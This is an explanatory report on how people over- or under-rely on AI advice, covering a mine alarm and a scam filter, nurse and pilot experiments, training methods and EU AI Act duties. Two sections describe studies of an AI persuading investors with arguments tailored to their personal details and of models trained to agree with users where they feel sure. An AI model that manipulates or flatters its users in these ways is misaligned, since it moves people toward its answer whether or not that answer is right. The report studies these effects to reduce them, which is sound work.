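Saberi recommends that companies draw up a risk matrix for each system and type of user. Saberi's own ratings lack information on likelihood, and the test can supply much of it.

Suppose that John evacuates on 40% of alarms in simulated shifts, whether they are genuine or false. With the earlier figures for the mine and 250 shifts a year, the matrix would look like this:

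| Error | John | An engineer who obeys every alarm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a genuine alarm | Once in 7 years | Never | Catastrophic |
| Evacuates for a false alarm | Once a year | 2 or 3 times a year | Minor |
| Stays because the alarm failed to sound | Once in 400 years | Once in 400 years | Catastrophic |

The matrix shows that making the sensor catch every danger would prevent one accident every 400 years, while getting John to respond to genuine alarms would prevent one every seven years.

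A matrix with only a few broad boxes can hide such a difference, since both events might count as "rare". A company that has numbers should keep them instead of converting them to categories. If leaving miners in danger is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary evacuations, the errors in John's column do as much harm as about 152 unnecessary evacuations a year, compared with about five for the engineer who obeys every alarm. If the test leaves a wide interval and the error could be catastrophic, a cautious company uses the worse end of the interval. For the operator with four bad switches in eight cases, that means planning for a rate of 78%.

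The organisation should decide before the test which results would delay deployment. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, run such tests for safety-critical work. They report in AI Frontiers that every AI system they tested had looked impressive on its own, which put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy it.

### A test with nurses

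In June 2025 Morey, Rayo and Woods published one of the largest of these tests in *npj Digital Medicine*. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

Participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in all four set-ups: no AI, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

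In AI Frontiers, the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. The percentages refer to how well participants told emergencies from other cases. If they rated emergency patients three points higher than the rest without AI, a 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close the gap, and a 120% loss would mean that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger.

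The AI performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it. When they saw its misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too, although the patient's data were on the same screen. Annotations did not prevent these errors. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers don't think the participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

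These results support testing cases where the AI performs well separately from cases where it performs poorly. If a tool improved nurses' judgment by 60% on nine patients out of ten and worsened it by 110% on the tenth, the average would be a gain of 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would buy the tool without learning that it worsens nurses' judgment for one patient in ten.

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude from their work that organisations should test AI together with the people who will use it, and should examine separately the cases in which the AI excels, struggles and fails. They advise against relying on patching each fault found in testing, because every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather use the results to help people recognise and recover from AI failures.

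Morey and Rayo's method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how people and a machine perform together as cases get harder. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, they say it aims to predict how the two will cope with situations that nobody has tested. A steady decline in performance would be easier to plan for than a sudden collapse.

The study is strong evidence that misleading predictions can lead people to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. It is weaker evidence about experienced staff, since only 12 participants were licensed nurses and no real patient depended on the ratings. The most misleading predictions do the most harm to people's judgments, so a hospital would need to know how often its own system makes them. Ten cases per person are far too few to identify which nurses are at risk. The researchers are promoting their own method, but they admit it is slower, more expensive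 and more demanding than testing an algorithm alone. They are developing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier.

### What does official guidance ask for?

Lenz (2026) writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for years requested evidence from user tests for some medical devices, but that manufacturers could not always tell which devices needed a test. On 29 May 2026, the FDA issued final guidance on which devices need one, replacing a draft from 2022.

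The new guidance sorts applications into three categories, which determine how much information about human factors a manufacturer should submit. DiAngelo, in *Final human factors submissions guidance offers revamped documentation system*, reports that the guidance adds considerations about the complexity of the device's interface and about the *use-related risk analysis*, in which the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong when people use the device and how much harm it would do. This analysis resembles the first step of the test procedure, which lists the decisions and the consequences of each error.

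A companion document, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), recommends how to carry out the work. It aims to ensure that new devices are safe and effective for "the intended users, uses and use environments". By the same principle, crowd workers with unlimited time are poor test subjects for a hospital's AI system.

This guidance covers medical devices, so it doesn't directly apply to John's mine or Jess's insurance company. Even in medicine, a usability test can miss a mismatch if it includes only correct outputs. A nurse who finds the prediction on the screen, reads it correctly and acts on it has used the interface as intended, but the test doesn't show whether the nurse would also act on a wrong prediction.

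Two broader documents are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Morey, Rayo and Woods wrote in 2025 that both call for human oversight but don't examine how AI changes the decisions of the people who work with it. This criticism is a little harsh on Article 14, which says that supervisors must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output. But an employer could warn every supervisor about that tendency without knowing how often they accept wrong advice.

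## Can choosing, training or reassigning workers close the mismatch?

Suppose tests show that John ignores most genuine alarms and that Jess accepts nearly every wrong verdict. Their employers could give the work to somebody else or try to change how John and Jess do it.

Saberi suggests that a company use its risk matrix to reassign jobs so that each AI system has workers whose way of making decisions suits it. Saberi calls this strategy effective but names no company that has tried it and gives no general rule for matching types of worker to systems.

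### Which operator suits which system?

The insurance company's two scam filters show how such a rule might work. Model A flags few emails, most of them scams. Model B catches nearly every scam but also flags 30 genuine emails a day.

Suppose that any of three employees could handle the day's 260 emails. The delegator follows the filter. The skeptic ignores it, recognises 80% of scams unaided and discards 5% of genuine emails by mistake. The interactor checks only the flagged emails, rescuing all the genuine ones but also letting through 5% of the scams among them. The last two columns give the day's harm as an equivalent number of lost genuine emails, first for cheap scams and then for expensive ones.

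| Operator and filter | Scams let through | Genuine emails lost | Harm if a scam equals 5 lost emails | Harm if a scam equals 100 lost emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegator, Model A | 20 | 2 | 102 | 2,002 |
| Interactor, Model A | 22 | 0 | 110 | 2,200 |
| Skeptic, either model | 12 | 10 | 70 | 1,210 |
| Delegator, Model B | 2 | 30 | 40 | 230 |
| Interactor, Model B | 4.9 | 0 | 25 | 490 |

Of the three workers, the skeptic does the least harm with Model A, because the filter misses more scams than the skeptic does, but the most harm with Model B. With Model B, the choice between the interactor and the delegator depends on how much a missed scam costs. The interactor makes about five errors a day and the delegator makes 32, but if missed scams are expensive, the delegator does less than half as much harm as the interactor.

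In general, let a system flag *t* real dangers and *f* harmless items. An interactor who dismisses a share *d* of the real dangers and a share *e* of the harmless items is less safe than a delegator if a missed danger does more than

*f* × *e* / (*t* × *d*)

times as much harm as a false alarm. For Model B this threshold is 30/2.9, or about 10.

In John's mine, 100,000 shifts bring 99 genuine alarms and 999 false ones. An engineer who checks each alarm might dismiss 90% of the false ones but also 5% of the genuine ones. Compared with an engineer who obeys every alarm, he would prevent about 900 unnecessary evacuations but leave miners in danger about five more times. The obedient engineer is therefore the safer choice if leaving miners in danger is more than about 180 times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation.

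A delegator can also be the better choice when accepting wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. Their overrides would have been worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did more than about twice the harm of rejecting right advice.

But delegators are a risk when a system gets worse. If scammers changed their tactics and Model B began to miss as many scams as Model A, Jess would let through 20 a day instead of two and might not notice. A company that relies on delegators has to keep checking the system's accuracy itself.

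The table also suggests that reassigning people may not be the best remedy. If the company has Model A and scams are expensive, replacing Jess with the skeptic reduces the harm from 2,002 to 1,210. Keeping Jess and buying Model B reduces it to 230, as long as she still believes the filter.

### Can an employer find the right person?

These calculations use error rates, which an employer can't infer from a decision-style questionnaire. Buckpassing scores barely predict how people use AI, and a job applicant can guess which answers the company wants. Behaviour also shifts with the task. For example, the developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code approved its actions without a close look. Saberi concedes that someone who appears to be an interactor may really be somewhere between an interactor and a delegator.

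Past performance is a better guide than the buckpassing questionnaire. The bail judges' results in the earlier and later halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for noise. If the results followed a bell curve, the better of two judges in the earlier half would also be better in the later half about 72 times in 100. An employer would do somewhat worse, because it sees only the noisy results. The equivalent figure for the questionnaire was only 59 in 100, even when comparing people with high scores to people with low ones.

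Choosing people who know the job may help too, though not always. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the others 76%. When the label came with written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Employers also need operators who accept the AI's advice when it is right, as well as resist it when it is wrong.

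In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that one common way to reduce bias is to test how susceptible people are to it before giving them a role. But they leave open whether standardised tests will ever become available for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. They also note that psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour.

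### What does the law allow?

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to give applicants a medical examination before offering them a job. Employers may examine current staff only if the examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A questionnaire about habits is usually not medical, but a test that can reveal a mental disorder may be. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken this law by making promotion decisions with a personality test that can help diagnose mental illness. By this standard, statements about logic and hunches are probably safe, but the Melbourne questionnaire's scale for anxious, hurried deciding is less clearly so.

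Even a non-medical test can break the law if it tends to screen out people with disabilities and the employer can't show that it is job-related and necessary. For example, someone with an anxiety disorder or attention deficit disorder might well score high on procrastination. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), similar rules have applied to tests that disproportionately exclude people by race, sex or national origin. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not change the statute, and applicants can still sue.

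Screening out buckpassers would be hard for an employer to defend, because average buckpassing scores differ between cultures and there is little evidence that the scores predict mistakes. US federal law prohibits age discrimination only against workers aged 40 and over, so young applicants, who tend to score higher, would have no federal age claim.

EU law protects workers of any age. Under the Employment Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of a particular age or with a disability at a disadvantage must be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Another directive applies the same test to racial and ethnic origin. Under data protection law, employers need a legal basis for storing the scores and may not collect more data than they need. Workers' consent is rarely enough, because they can't easily refuse. National rules can go further. In Germany, the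 works council, if there is one, has to approve staff questionnaires.

The EU's AI Act also treats AI that allocates tasks based on personal traits as high-risk. A company that used AI to match its workers with AI systems would therefore have one more high-risk system to oversee.

A test of the job itself, such as sorting emails the company already knows are scams or genuine, is easier to defend in both places because its link to the work is obvious. The employer may still have to adapt it for people with disabilities, for example by allowing extra time.

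### Does it help to tell people about their tendencies?

Training avoids most of these legal problems because nobody has to lose a job. Meissner and Keding advised companies to make executives aware of their own tendencies, but their experiment did not test whether this improves decisions.

Warnings about the AI itself have not prevented most errors. In the coding-agent experiment, programmers were warned but still missed most of the hidden defects. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, however, so the warning may still have helped.

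A general warning may also make people reject right advice. Take the earlier interactor who switched in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who was right. If a warning lowers both switch rates to 54%, joint accuracy changes by

−19% × 0.06 + 4% × 0.06 = −0.9 percentage points.

The warning would raise accuracy only if it cut the bad-switch rate by more than 4.75 points for each point it cut the good-switch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier call the opposite result overcorrection, where people discount the AI's output so much that the company loses the benefit of using it.

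A company that has tested its staff could tell each worker their own switch rates instead of calling them a skeptic or a delegator. The rates are more specific, but telling workers their rates also needs testing.

### Teaching people how the system fails

People could use specific information about a system's weaknesses to decide which outputs to doubt. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each included a melanoma score, a reliability score and an image of the areas that had influenced the assessment. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its quality.

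Each participant received one of five introductions to the system. One explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely participants' trust matched the system's performance, and only when they rated individual cases, not the system as a whole. The particular 15 cases a participant saw made considerably more difference than the introduction did.

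Participants' trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance as they went through the cases, but they never learned the true diagnoses, so they could not tell which assessments were wrong. The study also measured ratings rather than decisions about patients, so it doesn't show whether the introduction would prevent errors.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined more specific lessons about the kinds of question a language model often gets wrong. For example, users might be taught not to use the model for linear equations in one variable. An earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues improved people's accuracy when they worked with an image-recognition model, but not when they used a language model on exam questions.

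Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers of this kind / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers of this kind / right answers of this kind.

They searched 4,900 school mathematics problems for kinds of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5. The older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had five, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned it perfectly would have no warning of the other 89%. As models improve, there may be fewer patterns to teach, and a supplier's update can make the old lessons wrong.

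An error ratio of 0.5 means that the model is right two times out of three. In general, its accuracy on that kind of problem is 1/(1 + error ratio). Users gain from solving the problem themselves only if they are more accurate than the model.

In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, lessons made people better at predicting where the model would fail, but did not make people and model together more accurate. This may be because, as they point out, someone can rightly distrust an answer without being able to find a better one. The lessons could still be useful at work, where a doubtful employee can often ask a colleague.

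### Letting trainees experience failures

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid make some wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. Because the experiment was so small, it is better evidence that such training increases checking than that it prevents people from accepting wrong advice.

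This kind of training would suit Jess, who rarely finds out about a scam that her filter has missed. It could make John's decisions worse, because he has already had plenty of false alarms. He has probably never faced a genuine one, so his training should include simulated emergencies in which the alarm is right and ignoring it leaves miners in danger. Both of them need to practise on cases they seldom see at work, and to learn afterwards what the right decision was.

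The trainer also has to tell trainees how common each kind of case is at work. If the filter is wrong in half of the course's examples, Jess could become a skeptic.

### Does practice with an AI improve unaided judgment?

Deciding whether to accept advice depends partly on knowing how likely you are to be right yourself. People are well *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on whether people can learn to be well calibrated by watching an AI's probabilities.

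The 300 participants, all beginners, looked at images of white blood cells and judged how likely each was to be a *blast*, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw a prediction from an AI that was 94% accurate. In the final test they judged cells with neither feedback nor AI.

Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, but in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its high accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy and were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

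The researchers sorted each person's judgments into five ranges of probability and calculated

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²,

where *n*ₖ is the number of judgments in a range, *N* the total number, *p*ₖ the average probability the person gave and *f*ₖ the share of those cells that were blasts. Only the group with the cautious probabilities improved. Its error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which corresponds to a typical gap between stated and actual probabilities of about 25 percentage points before and 20 after.

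The researchers' model of the answers shows what changed. It relates the logarithm of the true odds to that of the stated odds:

log(true odds) = α × log(stated odds) + β.

For a perfectly calibrated person, α is 1 and β is 0. In the group with cautious probabilities, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55 and β fell from 0.13 to about zero after practice with the AI, so participants were less overconfident than before, but still overconfident. When a typical member said 90%, the chance of a blast was about 68% before practice and 77% afterwards.

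They did not become clearly better than the other groups at recognising blasts. Accuracy rose by three to four percentage points in every group. People seem to have answered more cautiously in general, without learning which cells called for more caution. The paper concludes that the cautious display worked because it suited overconfident beginners. An already cautious expert might need a different display.

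The result is promising because the lesson needed no teacher and the whole experiment took most people under an hour. But it shows little about overreliance, since participants received no advice in the final test. Someone who becomes less sure of their own answers may accept more advice, both right and wrong. Making every workplace system understate its confidence would also be a mistake. The paper cites evidence that people can make better decisions with an AI's help when it sounds more certain, and says that suppliers should disclose any change they make to its probabilities for teaching purposes.

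### How long do the effects last?

The blood-cell experiment tested people in the same session, so it can't show whether they were still more cautious the next day. The skin-lesion study was equally short.

Caution may fade quickly. The effect of seeing a coding agent fail seemed to wear off after a single task with correct code, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Neither study evaluated a training course, but both give employers a reason to repeat the test some months after training.

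### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act imposes duties on suppliers of AI (*providers*) and organisations that use it (*deployers*). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed some of these duties and postponed others. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, EU lawmakers fast-tracked this law so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old one of 2 August 2026.

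| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support staff in developing AI literacy | 2 February 2025, amended 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent overseers with authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

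The later dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The 2027 date applies to high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as recruitment. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. So in December 2026, only the literacy duty is in force.

Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, taking into account what staff already know and where they will use the system. Under the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. If Jess's employer were in the EU, it would have to offer her some suitable training or guidance, but would not have to show that she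 can recognise a scam.

Article 14 is more demanding. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this last requirement as a duty to print a warning. They argue that providers should have to take measures that actually reduce overreliance, because the article calls for effective oversight. The article names only overreliance, and they think this could encourage providers to design systems that people overrule too often. The deployer would then bear the consequences of the resulting errors. The article does not similarly mention John's habit of ignoring correct alarms, although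 a provider that properly explained the alarm's limits would have to tell him how to interpret it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 text kept this wording. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

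Training can't replace the "authority" and "support" that Article 26 requires. A bank would not meet this standard if it assigned oversight of loan decisions to a well-trained employee who had no power to change them. Laux and Ruschemeier also think it plausible that deployers must make overseers aware of automation bias, since deployers control causes of it such as workload, but Article 26 does not explicitly require this.

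Enforcement will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and that for some decisions nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records such as when an overseer approved each decision. They also suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

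Employers have little guidance on how to measure competence. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) proposes general awareness for all staff, training on specific systems for those who use them at work, and a documented assessment for anyone who oversees a high-risk system. The employer would review that assessment at least once a year and whenever the system changes. But Interface cites a review which found that researchers had validated existing AI literacy questionnaires for students and the general public, not for particular jobs. It advises against certificates for now because they could encourage untested courses. A company that tests its overseers on cases with known answers would at least have a record of whether they can catch the system's mistakes, which a certificate of attendance doesn't provide.

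## Can changing the system or the work process close the mismatch?

An employer can change the AI system or the procedure for using it, rather than retrain or replace workers, so that John's distrust and Jess's blind faith do less damage. Saberi suggests that a company might change its process to suit its staff and its AI, but doesn't say how. Researchers have tried several ways, mostly in short experiments or computer models.

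### Setting an alarm for the people who hear it

An alarm usually calculates a score and sounds when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. One standard way to choose the threshold is the Neyman–Pearson method, in which designers decide how many false alarms the operators can tolerate, then use the threshold that catches the most real dangers within that limit.

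*Evidence of Absence* (2026) applies this method to a driving system that uses sound to detect hidden hazards. The paper converts each limit into false alarms per hour, which shows that a small percentage can still mean many false alarms. A limit of 1% produced 58 per hour of hazard-free driving, and a limit of 5% produced 262. Few drivers would put up with even the lower rate, which is about one a minute. The figures are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes of hazard-free driving.

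In John's mine, the best alarm threshold depends on who is on duty. If the threshold were raised so that false alarms occurred on only 0.1% of safe shifts instead of 1%, about half of all alarms would be genuine. The system would still catch 94% of dangers, compared with 99% now, assuming the scores for safe and dangerous shifts follow bell curves of equal width.

For an engineer who obeys every alarm, the higher threshold is worse because it leaves miners in danger on six of every 100 dangerous shifts instead of one. John evacuates on only 40% of alarms, so he gets the miners out on about 40 of those 100 shifts. With the higher threshold, he would get them out more often if he obeyed more than 42% of alarms. But he would hear only one alarm every two years, so it would take him a very long time to notice the improvement by himself.

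In some systems, raising the alert threshold brings a much worse trade-off. In *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), which covers alerts about failing AI agents, going from the lowest threshold to the highest raised precision from 58% to 74% but cut recall from 48% to 9%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by tolerances that differ from site to site, so no single limit suits every workplace.

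An alarm can also have several levels. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* recommends labels such as low, medium and high confidence, because people find percentages hard to use. The mine could have a red alarm for scores above the higher threshold and an amber one for scores between the two. On the same assumptions, 94 of the 99 genuine alarms would be red. Only about one amber alarm in 180 would be genuine, so an engineer could check amber alarms before evacuating anybody.

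### Should people decide before they see the AI's answer?

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that push people to think before they accept an AI's recommendation. One design showed the recommendation only after people had entered their own decision, and another made them wait for it. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) concludes from this and later work that such designs can reduce overreliance but that users dislike them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

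A randomised experiment with trainee teachers supports having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, participants chose a teaching plan for a scenario and gave their reasons. Those who judged first were less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation, and judging first helped mainly when the AI was wrong. People who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than people who had no AI.

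This would suit Jess, who sees the filter's result before forming her own opinion. But the effect may not carry over to other jobs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who presumably needed the help most. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing designs can worsen automation bias.

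Deciding first probably won't help with John, because it would give him an answer to defend, as it did for the clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected.

The extra effort can also use up the time the AI was meant to save. If Jess spent 20 seconds judging each of the day's 260 emails before seeing the filter's verdict, she would need almost an hour and a half. Her company could ask for her own judgment only on emails that request a payment or a password. If those made up a tenth of the total, she would need about nine minutes.

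Another approach is to help people while they are still deciding. Zhang had 32 professional pilots choose an airport for an emergency landing in a flight simulator. Some saw recommendations once the emergency began. Others saw hints about problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, and a third group saw both. The rest saw only the airports' data.

In one scenario the AI rated Hanover highly because it ignored the heavy traffic there. Pilots who had only the recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots who had only the data. Pilots with hints were less likely to make this mistake than those with recommendations alone, but more likely than those without AI. Recommendations alone didn't save time compared with hints, because pilots had to check the recommendations.

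Zhang concludes that recommendations should come towards the end of the decision process. The study had only about eight pilots per version, so this idea is promising but not established. The Hanover result comes from a case built around a weakness of the AI, so it can't show which version would be safest over a year of ordinary flights.

### What if the AI gives no answer when it is unsure?

An AI system *abstains* when it withholds its advice, for example because its confidence is low. The remaining advice becomes more accurate, but the operator has to handle the difficult cases alone.

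Suppose an AI gets five of 100 cases wrong. It abstains from the ten cases with the lowest confidence scores, which include three of its errors. Its remaining advice is about 98% accurate instead of 95%. But it would have been right in seven of those ten cases, so abstaining improves the decisions of someone like Jess only if she gets more than seven of them right by herself.

Abstaining may also affect how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight financial decisions each. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could change their choice. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. Everybody received advice on the last two decisions.

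Among people who rated their financial skills highly, acceptance of the final advice was 53.3% with the abstaining AI and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among the others, it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not significant. The gain among the self-rated experts seems to come from preventing a decline in acceptance over time. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With the abstaining AI, acceptance went from 61% to 67%.

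The researchers attribute this to mental effort, because checking one recommendation after another is tiring. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less mental burden with the abstaining AI, but the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

All the advice in the experiment was sound, and the AI withheld it at random, so the results don't show whether people would also have accepted more bad advice. The experiment gives some hope for experienced workers like John, who may tire of constant advice. But in a mine, people take a silent alarm to mean that they are safe. An alarm that abstains therefore needs a separate signal for "cannot tell", and someone has to check when it gives that signal.

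### Matching the AI's confidence to the operator's

Many AI systems show their confidence as a percentage. Even an accurate percentage may not tell operators when to follow the AI, because they often know things that it doesn't. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study displays that fit the operator's own confidence. Let *h* be how confident the operator is that there is danger before seeing the AI's output, and let *b* be the AI's confidence that there is. The two are perfectly aligned if

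P(danger | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(danger | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

If the operator and the AI both rate the risk in one group of cases at least as high as in another, danger must be at least as common in the first group. The operator's rating doesn't have to equal the AI's.

When this condition holds, the operator can act whenever the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on how worried they are. Someone who distinguishes five levels of worry and sees the AI's confidence as one of 100 percentages then has to learn five thresholds, instead of the right response to each of 500 combinations.

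The paper measures performance while learning by *regret*, the total value lost over *T* decisions compared with the best possible rule. With *H* levels of human confidence and *B* levels of AI confidence, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*). With perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret on the order of √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), which doesn't depend on the number of AI confidence levels.

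Earlier work by two of the researchers found that people made better decisions when the two kinds of confidence were more closely aligned, but this was a correlation. The new experiments, which used learning algorithms on data from two human studies, suggest that the method tolerates imperfect alignment, but not that people would learn faster. The mathematics also assumes that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, whereas Jess rarely hears about the scams she has missed.

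### Should the AI agree with its user or make up for their weaknesses?

People tend to lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, even if the AI is right. They may then ignore it when they need it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn this into a simple model. People who feel sure keep their own answer. People who feel unsure follow the AI with probability *r*, which is one minus the share of the "sure" cases in which the AI disagrees with them. In the unsure cases, final accuracy is therefore

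*r* × AI's accuracy + (1 − *r*) × person's accuracy.

The table uses invented figures for a person who gets half of the unsure cases right alone.

| AI model | Disagrees when the person feels sure | AI's accuracy when the person feels unsure | Final accuracy when the person feels unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to cover weak spots | 40% | 90% | 74% |
| Trained to agree | 5% | 75% | 74% |
| Switches between the two | 5% | 90% | 88% |

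The first model gives better advice, but people follow it only 60% of the time. People trust the second model more, even though its advice is weaker. Amin and colleagues prove that one model can't be best at both giving good advice and earning trust if the two require different settings and people are sometimes wrong when they feel sure. Beyond a certain point, training a model to agree with people more makes it less accurate where they need help.

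The proposed solution is an *ensemble*, a system that combines several models. One model is trained to agree with people where they feel sure, and another to be accurate where they feel unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so nobody has to measure how sure the user feels.

Amin and colleagues tested the ensemble on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they confuse. The human–AI team was right 75.1% of the time with the ensemble, 70.9% with a single model trained to improve the team's results, and 69.1% with a standard AI.

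The researchers simulated these decisions without live users, using data on people's accuracy and confidence and the same model of trust that they had used to design the ensemble. If people's trust works differently from that model, the gains could shrink or disappear.

The ensemble alone was right 82.6% of the time, so the simulated users would have done better by always following it. The standard AI alone was right only 69.9% of the time, because the researchers had stopped its training at about human level. Some of the team's gain may therefore come from the more accurate AI.

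Training a model to agree with people where they feel sure is also risky for an alarm, because the model will repeat their confident mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, where people who feel sure ignore the AI. But John feels sure that the alarms are false. An alarm trained to agree with him would sound less often, and he would trust it more.

### Can an AI be too persuasive?

Suppliers could also fit an AI to the way a person talks or to the arguments that appeal to them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* tested both in an experiment with 240 American investors, who ranked three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. For one group, the AI matched its communication style to each participant's personality. For another, it tied its arguments to their job, income, family situation and values. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither.

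Matching the style had no reliable effect on decisions. When the style matched, 53.3% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% when it did not, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Tailored arguments raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved people's rankings closer to the AI's. Participants felt more influenced by the AI with tailored arguments but did not rate it as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy.

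All three companies were reasonable choices, so moving towards the AI's ranking made people's decisions neither better nor worse. The researchers had also assigned that ranking in rotation, regardless of the companies' merits, and the tailored arguments still moved people towards it. Such arguments might well move people towards bad advice too.

In the earlier example with a 95% accurate AI and an 80% accurate operator, suppose that tailored arguments raised both the good-switch rate and the bad-switch rate by 24 percentage points. The operator would make 4.6 more good switches and one more bad switch per 100 decisions. Accuracy would rise by 3.6 points, but total harm would rise too if a bad switch did more than about five times as much damage as a good one prevented. If the AI were less accurate than the operator, the same increase in both rates would lower accuracy.

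A company that judged the AI by how often people agreed with it would count both kinds of switch as success. User ratings would not have revealed the change in this experiment either. A safer aim is to make advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. For John, the system could show the sensor reading behind an alarm next to the normal range.

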